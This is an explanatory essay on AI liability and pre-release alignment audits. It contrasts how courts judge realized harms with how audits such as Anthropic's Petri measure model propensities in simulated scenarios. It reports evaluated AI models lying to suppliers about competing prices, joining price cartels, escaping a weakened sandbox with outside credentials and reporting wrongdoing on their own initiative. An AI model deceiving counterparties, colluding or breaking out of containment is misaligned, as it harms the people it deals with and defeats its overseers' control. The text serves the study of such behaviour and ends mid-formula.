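# Legal liability for realized harm and audits of AI model propensities

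## What a court judges and what an alignment audit judges

Legal liability and alignment audits both hold artificial intelligence to a standard of conduct. Liability is a legal duty to answer for a harm or an offence, usually by paying damages or a penalty. Courts impose it on people and companies, mostly after something has gone wrong. An alignment audit is a structured investigation of how an AI model tends to behave. The model's developer or an outside evaluator conducts it before release, largely by putting the model into simulated situations and examining what it does. Evaluators often describe their findings in words that lawyers also use, such as "fraud" and "collusion", so readers can easily take these findings for legal judgments. Whether a finding is, or could become, a legal judgment depends on what courts and audits each examine.

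### A lie about a rival bid

Suppose a café chain uses an AI agent with access to email and an ordering system to buy its paper cups. The chain tells the agent to get the best price it can and doesn't mention honesty. The agent emails a wholesaler that a rival has offered the same cups for less, when no rival has made an offer. The wholesaler believes the email, cuts its price to the invented figure and supplies cups at that price for a year. It would otherwise have charged its usual price, so it has lost the difference. Nobody at the café chain read the email before it was sent, and nobody at the model's developer knew about the deal.

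The case is made up, but a very similar exchange has taken place in a simulation. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a test in which each AI model runs a vending machine business for one simulated year. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 paid its supplier $1.35 per soda. Thirteen steps later, it told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price it had asked the first supplier for and been refused. The competing supplier matched the $1.00 price.

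That supplier was simulated, so nobody lost money. The wholesaler in the constructed case lost money, so a court would have something to decide.

### The court's question

A judge hearing the wholesaler's claim wants to know who did what to whom, and what loss resulted. The claim belongs to tort, the part of civil law under which people who have been wronged sue whoever is responsible, usually for compensation. In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the obvious tort is deceit, also called fraudulent misrepresentation. Roughly, the wholesaler has to show that someone made a false statement of fact, knowing it was false or not caring whether it was true, and meant the wholesaler to act on it. The wholesaler also has to show that it did act on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

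Each part of that claim refers to something that happened. The loss has to be a realized harm, meaning an injury or loss that has occurred, rather than a risk of one. A second wholesaler that the agent might have lied to, but didn't, has no claim. The lie also has to have caused the loss. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that under US law the injured party must demonstrate the right sort of causal chain between what the defendant did and the injury. If the first wholesaler had already decided to cut its prices that month, the email cost it nothing, even though it was false.

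Most legal wrongs also require a mental element, which may be intent, knowledge, recklessness or carelessness. There are exceptions, and Van der Merwe and colleagues note that people who keep wild animals or store explosives in populated areas may have to pay even if they took all due care. But deceit does require a mental element, which makes the purchasing agent a difficult case. The agent produced the false sentence, but according to *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026), AI systems do not at present count as legal actors, meaning entities that can have legal duties, and concepts such as intent do not necessarily suit them. The people who do have legal duties, at the café chain and at the developer, knew nothing of the email.

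So the court judges a person or a company rather than the model, and the act it judges may be quite different from the lie. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a case in which a user tells a model to make money and the model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended. The developer may then be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions before release. In the cup case, the wholesaler might do better to argue that the café chain was careless in letting the agent negotiate unsupervised than that anyone meant to deceive.

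### The auditor's question

An auditor who examines the same model before release wants to know how often, and under what conditions, it would lie. At that stage there is no wholesaler and no loss to investigate.

An alignment audit judges a model's dispositions, meaning what it would do under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever occur. A wine glass is fragile in this sense even if nobody ever drops it. Similarly, a model may be disposed to invent rival bids before it has negotiated with anyone. Audits measure this disposition as a propensity, which is how readily the model behaves in a given way across a stated range of situations.

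Propensity differs from capability, which is what a model can do when it tries or when someone asks it to. Any model fit to negotiate by email can write a false quote, so an auditor would learn almost nothing about whether it would do so from testing whether it can. Kolt and colleagues find that researchers who test AI systems on law have mostly measured capability, meaning how well the systems carry out legal tasks. Few have measured whether an AI agent complies with the law while doing another task, such as whether it avoids fraudulent claims when it writes an advertisement.

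The vending machine results show that models with similar outcomes can behave differently. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model's score is its bank balance at the end of a simulated year, which is a measure of capability. Two OpenAI models had similar average scores, $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra and $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol. Yet Andon Labs reports that Astra never lied, while Sol is the first GPT model it has seen lie to suppliers. Someone who read only the balances would have thought the two were much the same as purchasing agents. The finding about Astra covers only a handful of simulated years, so it does not guarantee that the model would be honest in another.

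The simulated year is a long and fairly rich example of a scenario, a simulated situation in which an evaluator observes the model. *Vending-Bench 2*, a summary by Epoch AI, which tracks AI capabilities, lists inventory, pricing, daily fees and supplier negotiation among the things the model must manage, and mentions that some suppliers are adversarial. Vending-Bench is not itself an alignment audit, because its score counts only money. The findings about honesty come from the models' reasoning, notes and emails, and an auditor could use the same scenario and read the same material mainly to assess honesty.

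An auditor then has to decide what counts as a lie, which is difficult because models often misremember prices. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window (the text available to it as it writes) or the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up on purpose. In another run, for example, Opus 5.5 gave a new supplier a long list of prices that its previous distributor had supposedly charged, and every price was between 78 and 80 per cent of what the model had really paid. Faulty memory does not produce errors that regular. Andon Labs' rule serves the same purpose as the knowledge requirement in the law of deceit, but it doesn't require any claim about what goes on in a model's mind, if it has one. A court might or might not accept the rule as a substitute for proof of knowledge.

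An audit's finding also includes the conditions of the test. In multi-player games where the models ran competing vending machines, Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, proposed or joined price cartels in all six games it played. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the others, and that every email a model sent to management got the same automated reply and led to no action. Those games can't show how Opus 5 would behave with a manager who answered its emails. Testing that would require another scenario. The newer Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about thirty times and never took part. A court would have no reason to count cartels that a company considered and declined to join, but an auditor would count those refusals as evidence of how the model tends to behave.

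### The two procedures side by side

| | A court that hears a liability claim | An auditor who examines a model |
|---|---|---|
| Object judged | An act, such as sending the false email or leaving the agent unsupervised | A disposition: the model's readiness to write such emails |
| Timing | After the harm | Before release |
| Agent | A person or company with legal duties | The model |
| Context | The facts of the actual deal | Scenarios that the auditor selects or builds |
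| Harm required | Usually, and the claimant has to prove it | No |
| Kind of proof | Evidence that, more likely than not, this defendant wrongfully caused this loss | Rates of behaviour over many runs, with a margin of error |
| Consequence of the verdict | Damages, or dismissal of the claim | The developer may retrain, restrict, delay or release the model |

The rows separate courts and audits more neatly than practice does, especially on timing. In *Mapping AI Policy*, a primer for lawmakers, Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) class testing before deployment as a way to prevent harm, and they point out that tort liability both responds to harm and prevents it. It compensates injured people after the fact, and the prospect of having to pay gives companies a reason to take care beforehand. But courts do not ordinarily judge conduct before it causes harm. Curl and Rozenshtein also note that acting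 early requires someone to predict the harm, which is difficult for a technology with so many uses. The judge in the cup case has the email and the invoices, while the auditor has to think of cup deals in advance, along with everything else that buyers might ask the model to do.

On context, Curl and Rozenshtein compare an AI model to an electric motor, whose safety depends on the machine it is built into. Similarly, a false sentence about a rival bid is a lie when the café chain's agent sends it to a wholesaler, but it deceives nobody when the same model writes it for a novelist who wants a scene with a crooked buyer. An auditor who reports that a model lies in some percentage of cases therefore tells readers very little unless the report also describes the cases.

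### Can a rule about acts judge a disposition?

A rate is a measurement. Saying that the rate is too high, or that the model is fit to negotiate, is a dispositional verdict, which is a judgment that a person, animal, product or model has an acceptable or unacceptable disposition. Such a verdict needs a standard. The law against deceit seems to offer one, since it is public and old, and courts have worked out its details over many disputes. But it is an act-based norm, a legal rule that forbids or requires a particular act in particular circumstances. Can a rule made for acts support a verdict about a disposition?

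One answer is that the norm has nothing to apply to until someone acts. In the audit, the model makes a false statement, but the supplier who receives it is simulated, so nobody relies on it or loses anything. For an untested situation, there is only a forecast that the model would make a false statement, and even a well-founded forecast is not a breach of the law against deceit. A person who would cheat a supplier but never gets the chance has deceived no supplier, and most people would think it wrong for a court to make that person pay damages. Legal rules also get much of their meaning from the particulars of real disputes, including what the buyer said and what the seller already knew, and a rate across a thousand simulated negotiations averages those particulars away. On this view, the auditor's finding may be very important as a warning or as a reason to keep the model off the market,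 but it cannot be derived from the law of deceit.

The opposing answer is that we can judge a disposition to break a norm by that same norm. When we call a buyer dishonest, we mean that he is ready to do what the rule against lying forbids, and we don't need a separate rule about character to say so. Kolt and colleagues propose something close to this for AI. They want designers to use the content of legal rules as a target for a model's behaviour, as if the model were a human actor. One of their examples is a system that avoids fraudulent representations when it markets a product, whether or not the law on fraud applies to that system. They separate this proposal from the allocation of liability, which they leave to tort and regulation. Their claim is about what the model should be like, and it doesn't depend on anyone having grounds to sue.

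The two sides could agree on every fact of the cup case and still disagree about where the auditor's standard came from. Suppose an audit before release had shown the model inventing rival bids in some share of its simulated negotiations. Both sides would accept the figure, and both would accept that no wholesaler could yet claim damages. If the auditor then called the model unacceptable, those who think the legal norm extends to audits would say that the auditor had applied the law against deceit to a new object. Their opponents would say that the auditor had chosen their own standard, perhaps a very good one, and expressed it in legal terms.

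## How a court decides liability for harm involving an AI model

If the wholesaler in the cup case argues that the café chain was careless, its claim is in negligence, the tort of harming someone through a lack of reasonable care. Negligence covers most accidents. To decide whether a company took enough care, a judge has to consider what risks the company could have foreseen, which brings the court closer to the auditor's concerns.

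### The five elements of negligence

Lawyers usually divide a negligence claim into duty, breach, factual causation, scope of liability and damage, and a claimant must establish all of them to win.

Courts consider duty first because the defendant may not have owed the claimant a legal duty of care. Duty is rarely hard to establish when the harm is bodily injury or property damage. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, everyone has a general duty under US tort law to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property. A company owes that duty to anyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, even if they have no contract with it.

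The wholesaler has lost only money, though, and the duty to avoid causing purely financial loss is much narrower. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, *Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026) explains that, traditionally, nobody has a duty to take care against causing "pure" economic loss unless a contract or some other special relationship connects the two sides. Pure economic loss is loss that doesn't follow from harm to the claimant's person or property. The café chain negotiated with the wholesaler and went on to buy from it, so a court might well find that the chain owed it a duty. The model's developer never dealt with the wholesaler, so a claim against the developer would probably fail for lack of a duty, even if it trained the model carelessly.

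A defendant breaches the duty by taking less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have. Courts look at earlier decisions, expert opinion and the safety customs of the industry. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that if the defendant broke a statute designed to prevent the sort of harm that occurred, a court will often treat this as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But obeying regulations is not usually enough to escape liability.

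Factual causation requires that the loss would not have happened without the breach. This may be hard to prove when an AI model is involved. If a criminal steals someone's bank login with a model's help, the victim may never learn that the criminal used a model, let alone which one.

Scope of liability, which lawyers also call proximate cause, limits how far responsibility extends. Courts generally don't hold a careless defendant liable for injuries that nobody could have foreseen. If a third party misused the defendant's product in an unforeseeable way, they tend to treat the misuse as breaking the chain of causation. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that AI companies' public warnings about misuse will make it harder for those companies to call it unforeseeable. They also admit that foreseeability is pliable, and that US states have reached very different results about gun manufacturers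 and mass shootings. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, a woman claims in a Florida case that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit on grounds of both scope of liability and duty, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn.

Finally, the claimant must have suffered damage of a kind that the law recognises. If the wholesaler had ignored the email and kept its price, it would have no negligence claim, even though the café chain's lack of supervision would have been just as bad.

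### Weighing a risk after the event

The best-known account of breach comes from a US judge, Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Under Hand's formula, the owner is in breach if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

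Suppose the café chain could have paid someone $600 a year to read the agent's emails to suppliers before they went out. Without that check, there is a 5 per cent chance each year that a false email will cost a supplier $20,000. P × L is then 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000. That is more than $600, so the chain was careless not to pay, assuming the reader would have caught every false email. A reader who caught only half of them would prevent $500 of expected loss, which is less than the $600 fee, so the chain could reasonably do without one. Although the formula makes the reasoning explicit, courts seldom have such figures, and judges more often tell juries to consider what a reasonable person would have done.

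The model's propensity to lie is one factor in P. The 5 per cent might come from a model that invents a rival bid in one negotiation out of 1,000, a chain that negotiates 100 times a year, and suppliers who believe half of the lies (0.001 × 100 × 0.5 = 0.05). If the developer has 10,000 customers like this chain, the same propensity causes about 500 costly lies a year and losses of about $10 million. A precaution that would be far too expensive for one café chain could then be cheap for the developer. Under the formula, a modest rate of misbehaviour can therefore be a strong reason for care, but a court needs to know a great deal about how people use the model as well as how the model behaves.

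The court also has to estimate P from what a careful company could have known before the email went out, so P isn't 1 just because the agent then lied. An auditor could have made the same calculation before release. But to establish liability, the claimant must show both an unreasonable risk and an actual injury. A chain that skips the check for ten years owes no damages if its agent happens to stay honest. If a chain pays for a sensible check and still misses a lie, it has met its duty, and the wholesaler bears the loss.

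### Comparing what happened with what didn't

Judges also reason about events that never took place. To decide whether there was a breach, they ask what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done with the information available at the time. To decide factual causation, they apply the but-for test, which asks whether the claimant would have suffered the loss without the breach.

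In the cup case, the court would consider what would have happened if the chain had made the check it failed to make, with the wholesaler, the email and the market for cups unchanged. If someone checking the email would have asked to see the rival's quote and stopped the email, the chain's failure to check caused the loss. If a reasonable chain would only have checked emails on Mondays, and this email went out and did its damage on a Friday, that failure didn't cause the loss. The court doesn't need to know what the agent would have told other suppliers in other months, though an auditor would want to know this.

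The but-for test is harder to apply to a developer. Better training might have cut the rate of invented bids from one in 1,000 to one in 5,000, but that doesn't show whether the improved model would have told this lie to this wholesaler. A similar difficulty came up in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case. According to Law360's *Amicus Warns Against Immunity, Lays Out Path Forward In ChatGPT Defamation Case*, an amicus (an outside party who files a brief) urged the court to ask whether the claimant had identified a design decision that would have prevented the particular outputs about him. The amicus also doubted that awareness of a general risk of false output could be enough to establish fault.

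### Why nobody can sue the model

The wholesaler can't sue the agent that wrote the email, because AI models are not legal persons. Unlike a human or a company, a model can't answer a claim in court or own property, so it has no money to pay damages.

Changing the legal status of AI models would leave the mental element of liability unsettled. Before the ruling in *Walters*, a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute quoted the argument that chatbots cannot be careless or reckless and probably cannot know that a statement is false. US defamation law requires public figures to prove knowledge of falsity or something close to it. The commentary pointed out that, if the argument holds, they could never win against OpenAI unless someone had told its officials about a specific falsehood and the officials had done nothing about it.

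A court may find it easier to attribute carelessness to a model than knowledge, because it could look at what the model did without claiming to know what it thought. Ramakrishnan accepts that a model sometimes goes through something like deliberation, which a court could find unreasonable. But a model may also produce a wrong diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could follow. A court could handle such cases by calling a model negligent if it errs more often than some benchmark, such as the error rate of careful doctors. The court would then be judging a rate, which is very close to what an auditor does.

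Ramakrishnan thinks this fails for two reasons. First, if nearly all competent doctors come to rely on the same diagnostic model, the model's error rate will also be theirs, so it could never count as negligent. Second, general-purpose models often have no sensible comparison group. It is unclear which humans a court should compare with a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. If the court compares the assistant with other AI agents instead, it has to decide whether they should share the assistant's architecture, computing budget or tasks, and Ramakrishnan finds no principled way to choose. This second objection seems right for the household assistant. It is less convincing for narrow tasks such as buying cups, where a court could compare the agent with human buyers if there were data on how often those buyers invent rival bids.

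For now, plaintiffs bring claims against the developer or the deployer, the business that puts the model to use, over what that company did. In one hypothetical from van der Merwe and colleagues, researchers prompt a model to write a computer worm during a test, and the worm escapes and damages millions of machines. The court would examine the researchers' containment measures. In another, a company releases a model without evaluating how criminals could misuse it, and the court would examine the decision to release.

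### Garcia and Raine

Most lawsuits against chatbot companies have not yet produced a judgment on these questions. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI, in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February after a long attachment to one of its chatbots. *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (Duffy, 2026) reports that the suit alleged the company lacked proper safety measures and did not respond adequately when Sewell expressed thoughts of self-harm.

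The companies argued that constitutional protection for free speech barred the case. Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in May 2025 and let the case go ahead, according to Reuters' *Google, AI firm settle lawsuit over teen’s suicide linked to chatbot*. In January 2026, before any trial, the defendants, who included Google and Character.AI's two founders, settled with Garcia and with the claimants in four related cases on undisclosed terms. The claimants' lawyers told Legal Newsline that the agreement in principle covered all the claims that families had filed against the company over injuries to minors (*Orlando mom whose son took own life settles AI chatbot suit*). No court decided whether the company had been careless or whether its carelessness caused the death. Character.AI went bankrupt in October 2026, as Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion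 Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, so even claimants with strong cases may recover little from it.

*Raine v. OpenAI* began in a California court in August 2025. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and gave him detailed instructions. They accuse OpenAI of distributing a defective product and failing to warn parents of known dangers. OpenAI responded in November 2025, as Thubron describes in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*. It denies that ChatGPT caused the death and says that Raine had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts from the age of 11, years before he used it. This is partly an argument about but-for causation. OpenAI also says that his use was unauthorised and unforeseeable, which concerns the scope of liability. The family's lawyer replied that Raine had engaged with ChatGPT in the way that its makers had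 programmed it to act. Ramakrishnan's article, which draws on sources from as late as April 2026, cites only the complaint in the case, so a court may not yet have tested any of these claims.

Tech Justice Law (2026), which acts for the claimants, announced three more suits in October that accuse OpenAI of negligence, one over the death of a 15-year-old. In a case about the February 2026 killings in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, British Columbia claims that OpenAI was negligent because it closed the killer's account over violent content without telling the police. Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the conversations did not meet its threshold of an imminent and credible risk. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered most of the conversations into the public record. The court can decide British Columbia's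 claim without knowing how ChatGPT usually responds to talk of violence, because the claim concerns one account that OpenAI had already noticed.

### Walters, where the general tendency didn't count as fault

*Walters v. OpenAI* ended in a ruling that deals directly with a model's tendency to err. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After more attempts it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from the foundation. ChatGPT had made up the accusation. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that it was false and never published it, but Walters sued for defamation, the tort of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement.

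In May 2025, a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, gave judgment for OpenAI without a trial. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports three grounds for her decision: a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted that he had suffered no damage.

On fault, Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people at random. The ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish* reports this argument and Cason's reply. In her order, as quoted by Goldman (2025) in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Cason rejected the idea that a publisher is negligent "merely because it knows it can make a mistake". She wrote that such a rule would impose strict liability,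 because OpenAI would be liable for any mistaken output however much care it took. So the court refused to treat a known general tendency to err as fault in the particular case.

The refusal is narrow. Walters had presented no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company led the industry in reducing such errors. If a claimant showed that competitors had a cheap method for halving the rate of invented accusations, and that OpenAI had ignored it, the rate would help prove that OpenAI had fallen short of the standard of a reasonable publisher. The decision also came from a trial court in one state applying defamation law, and the court had two other grounds for the same result.

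ChatGPT's well-known tendency to make errors helped OpenAI's case. Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot sometimes produced fiction, and OpenAI's disclaimers warned users about it, so the court thought that a reasonable user in his position would have checked the accusation before believing it. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, doubts that this reasoning will last as people come to trust chatbots more, and expects harder cases in which readers rely on a false statement or spread it. Goldman worries that OpenAI is so large that it effectively sets the industry standard by which courts judge it, so it will probably always meet that standard, while smaller companies may not.

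### Losses that negligence law leaves out

Unlike the claimants in the cases about injury or death, the wholesaler hasn't suffered a familiar kind of harm, and Ramakrishnan thinks that many future victims of AI agents will be in the same position. In one example from the article, which closely resembles the cup case, a user tells a model to keep an online business profitable, and the model defrauds an innocent person to do it. Ramakrishnan finds it obvious that a careless developer should have to pay, but under the traditional rule it wouldn't, because the victim has lost only money and has no special relationship with the developer.

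New York's highest court applied the rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), when it refused to make accountants pay a lender who had lost money relying on their carelessly prepared report on a client's finances. To show how badly the rule fits AI agents, Ramakrishnan imagines a famous stock trader whose parrot escapes and says plausible things about the markets. Anyone who trades on the parrot's remarks and loses money has no claim against its owner. Under the traditional duty, a developer whose model defrauds people is in the same position as the parrot's owner.

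Ramakrishnan calls these gaps "remedial black holes", and they aren't limited to financial losses. For example, an AI system that a shop uses to detain suspected thieves might lock in an innocent customer. False imprisonment is a tort, but most courts require intent, and the developer never intended to imprison anyone. A model might also sexualise its conversations with a child and cause severe distress. Negligence law generally gives no remedy for distress alone, except in a few special situations.

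If courts filled the gaps with a general duty to avoid causing financial loss or distress, that duty would cover far too much. A developer might have to compensate users who grieve when it retires a model. Even a duty not to enable fraud would apply to a programming teacher whose student later used the lessons to cheat people online.

### Two proposals for changing the law

Ramakrishnan therefore proposes a narrower duty. Developers would have to take care not to create and release agents whose behavior would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human did the same. In the cup case, the wholesaler would no longer need a prior relationship with the developer, but it would have to show that the agent's email would have been deceit if a comparable human had sent it, that the developer had been careless about the risk of such an email, and that this carelessness caused the loss.

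The article gives several reasons why judges could adopt this duty without waiting for legislation. Many developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and governments may have held back from regulation partly for that reason. Courts have also created new torts before, such as those that protect privacy, when the existing ones conflicted with widely shared moral views. The strongest reason is that the developer, unlike a teacher whose student turns to fraud, made the agent, including its disposition to do wrong. Ramakrishnan finds some support in a New York decision that let a fraud victim sue a bank for negligent supervision of an employee. The argument from promises is weaker, as the article partly concedes, because the wholesaler probably never heard of any promise and did not rely on one.

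The second proposal would make breach easier to prove. A claimant usually needs experts to explain what a careful developer would have done, and few people outside the large AI companies know. Ramakrishnan adds that many independent experts used to work at those companies and may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. The article therefore suggests a malfunction doctrine. If the claimant shows that the model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case goes to a jury, which may find that the developer was careless even without further evidence of breach.

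Product liability law already has a similar rule in many US states, and negligence law has *res ipsa loquitur*, which lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that ordinarily happens only when someone has been careless. Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. One covers conduct that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it, and the other covers violations of a clear expectation of safety. A chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself would meet either definition. A plaintiff who showed a malfunction could still lose, because the jury could decide that the developer had taken reasonable care.

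### Would these changes make courts judge propensities?

Ramakrishnan writes throughout about a developer's failure to test a model for "propensities" to defraud or imprison people. A reader might conclude that the two proposals would have courts judge a model's propensities under tort law.

A developer can't take care against releasing a dishonest agent without finding out how the agent tends to behave, so the duty of care amounts to an obligation to look for bad propensities and deal with them. But the court would still judge the care taken. One developer might test thoroughly, reduce invented bids to one in 10,000 negotiations and find no affordable way to go lower. Another might do no testing and happen to release a model that lies once in 50,000 negotiations. If each model then cheats a wholesaler, the careful developer has a good defence, even though its model lies more often. The careless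 developer doesn't have that defence, but it would still escape liability if testing could not have prevented the lie.

The malfunction doctrine has less to do with propensities, because the claimant would need to prove only a single piece of behaviour. A model that invented a bid after a million honest negotiations would have malfunctioned just as clearly as one that invented bids every week. The jury then infers something about the developer's care without having to decide how the model usually behaves.

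The doctrine does change how a court uses the legal norm. A court would apply the law of deceit to a model's email and conclude that the email would have been unlawful if a human had sent it, although the model has no legal duties and perhaps no intentions. This gives some support to the view that an auditor can apply the same law to a simulated email, since the court would also be using the norm to describe the behaviour of something that cannot break the law. But the court would be judging one real email that had cost someone money, and Ramakrishnan's proposal gives no reason to think that a court would apply the norm in the same way to the rate at which a model writes such emails.

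### Strict and vicarious liability

Some scholars would hold a developer strictly liable for the harm its models cause, however careful it was. Ramakrishnan cites Renee Henson, who defends strict liability for catastrophic harms from AI, and Gabriel Weil, who would combine it with punitive damages. Strict liability would spare victims the argument about what a careful developer would have done, which they are badly placed to win. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that it gives companies an especially clear incentive to go beyond what regulations require.

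Strict liability would also make developers pay roughly in proportion to their models' propensities, and courts wouldn't have to measure those propensities. The developer whose model tells 500 costly lies a year would face claims of up to $10 million if the law covered that kind of loss and every victim sued. Halving the rate would save it up to $5 million. Under negligence, the developer would owe nothing for the remaining lies once it had taken reasonable care.

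Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account than strict liability of the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. A developer collects only part of the value of its models, so if it had to pay for all of the harm, it might hold back models that do more good than harm. Judges may also be unwilling to impose strict liability on developers. Courts already apply it to abnormally dangerous activities but rarely add to the list, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that courts typically don't impose it on manufacturers for dangerous objects that have left their control.

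Vicarious liability would treat the developer somewhat like an employer, who has to pay for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. Ramakrishnan concedes that this would fill many of the gaps, since the developer would answer directly for its model's deceit or false imprisonment. But the court would first have to decide that the model had committed a tort, which requires settling what intent or carelessness means for a model. Vicarious liability would also miss other companies that may be at fault and that negligence can reach. An outside firm that grossly botched the tests for fraud isn't plausibly the model's employer, and neither is a supplier of bad training data.

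The choice between negligence and strict liability matters more if models often do serious wrong even when their developers are careful. If ordinary care prevents nearly all fraud by AI agents, negligence with Ramakrishnan's changes would compensate most victims. If agents still sometimes cheat after the best available training, negligence would leave many wholesalers with a loss and nobody to sue, and the case for strict liability would be much stronger.

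## How an alignment audit measures a model's tendencies

To apply the Hand formula to the purchasing agent, a court would need a rough estimate of how often the agent invents rival bids. The agent has no real negotiations to count before release, so a developer that wants this estimate has to simulate them. People can write the scenarios and play the suppliers, but that takes a long time, so Anthropic built Petri, an open-source program that uses one AI model to test another.

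### From seed instruction to score

Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. An audit begins with a seed instruction, a researcher's plain-language description of what to test. A seed for the cup case might tell Petri to have the model buy cups for a small business, set a target price that no supplier will accept, and see whether the model makes up competing quotes.

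A second AI model, the auditor model, reads the seed and makes a plan. It writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before any conversation starts. Then it plays everyone the target model deals with. It can also invent tools for the target, such as an email account or an ordering system. When the target emails a wholesaler, no real email is sent. The auditor model writes a reply, and the target receives it as if the wholesaler had answered.

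The auditor model can also roll the conversation back and change what happens next. If the target admits to the wholesaler that it has no other quote, the auditor model might go back three messages, have the café's owner complain about costs, and see what the target writes this time. It can also write the first few words of the target's answer and let the target continue. An auditor can therefore run both versions of events, at least in simulation, while a judge applying the but-for test has to imagine how events would have gone without the breach.

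When the conversation ends, a judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 0 to 1 on several dimensions, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Researchers compare the average scores and read the most worrying transcripts themselves. In Petri's first trial, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seeds. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used 181 seeds. Two auditor models each ran every seed once, which produced 362 transcripts per target, and three judge models scored each transcript.

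In the current version, Petri 3.0, users can modify the auditor and the target separately. Anthropic has handed development to Meridian Labs, an AI evaluation non-profit, so that others will see Petri's results as neutral.

Pre-release audits are larger than these trials. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) copied the settings of Anthropic's release audits and generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an outside summary of Anthropic's procedure, reports 2,300 sessions per model, drawn from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios and scored on roughly 30 dimensions.

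### What the score measures

A Petri score is an average over scenarios that researchers chose, often because they expected them to bring out bad behaviour. Suppose an auditor runs the purchasing agent equally often in two scenarios. In one, the café will close unless cup prices fall, and the agent invents a bid in 40 per cent of runs. In the other, the café is placing an ordinary reorder, and the agent does so in 1 per cent of runs. The overall rate is 20.5 per cent.

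The rate in real use depends on the deployment distribution, which is how often each kind of situation occurs in use. If one real negotiation in 100 resembles the desperate scenario, the agent will invent bids in 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.39 per cent of real negotiations. The agent has the same dispositions in both calculations. In general, the overall rate is the sum of w × p over all scenarios, where p is the model's failure rate in a scenario and w is that scenario's share of all cases. An audit measures p for the scenarios it includes, but the auditor chooses w.

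Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* says the frequency of seeds that could plausibly bring out a given behaviour is "largely arbitrary", so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models. For example, in the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that the model did slightly worse on overall misaligned behaviour than one of its Opus models. Comparisons can also mislead. Anthropic warns that researchers who search for failures often tailor scenarios to the models they are working with, so another model may get a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario that would have made it fail.

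Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test that Anthropic designed to provoke failures. Anthropic gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off computing environment). The models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5. The drop is good evidence that the newer model is less prone to break out, but the rates are a poor guide to how often either model would do so for a customer, because few customers set tasks that require it.

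Auditors can learn more by changing one feature of a scenario at a time, because a single score for a tendency can hide differences between versions of the scenario. Anthropic placed models in fictional organisations, gave them evidence of wrongdoing and scored their attempts to report it. GPT-5 scored about 0.25 in the original scenario, but under 0.05 when the instructions no longer gave it freedom to act on its own.

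### Modelling a propensity separately from the test

If a score depends on the mix of scenarios, it would help to have a measure of the model that doesn't. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose one, based on a method that psychologists use to score exams. In the exam version, the probability that someone answers a question correctly is

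P = σ(a(θ − b)),

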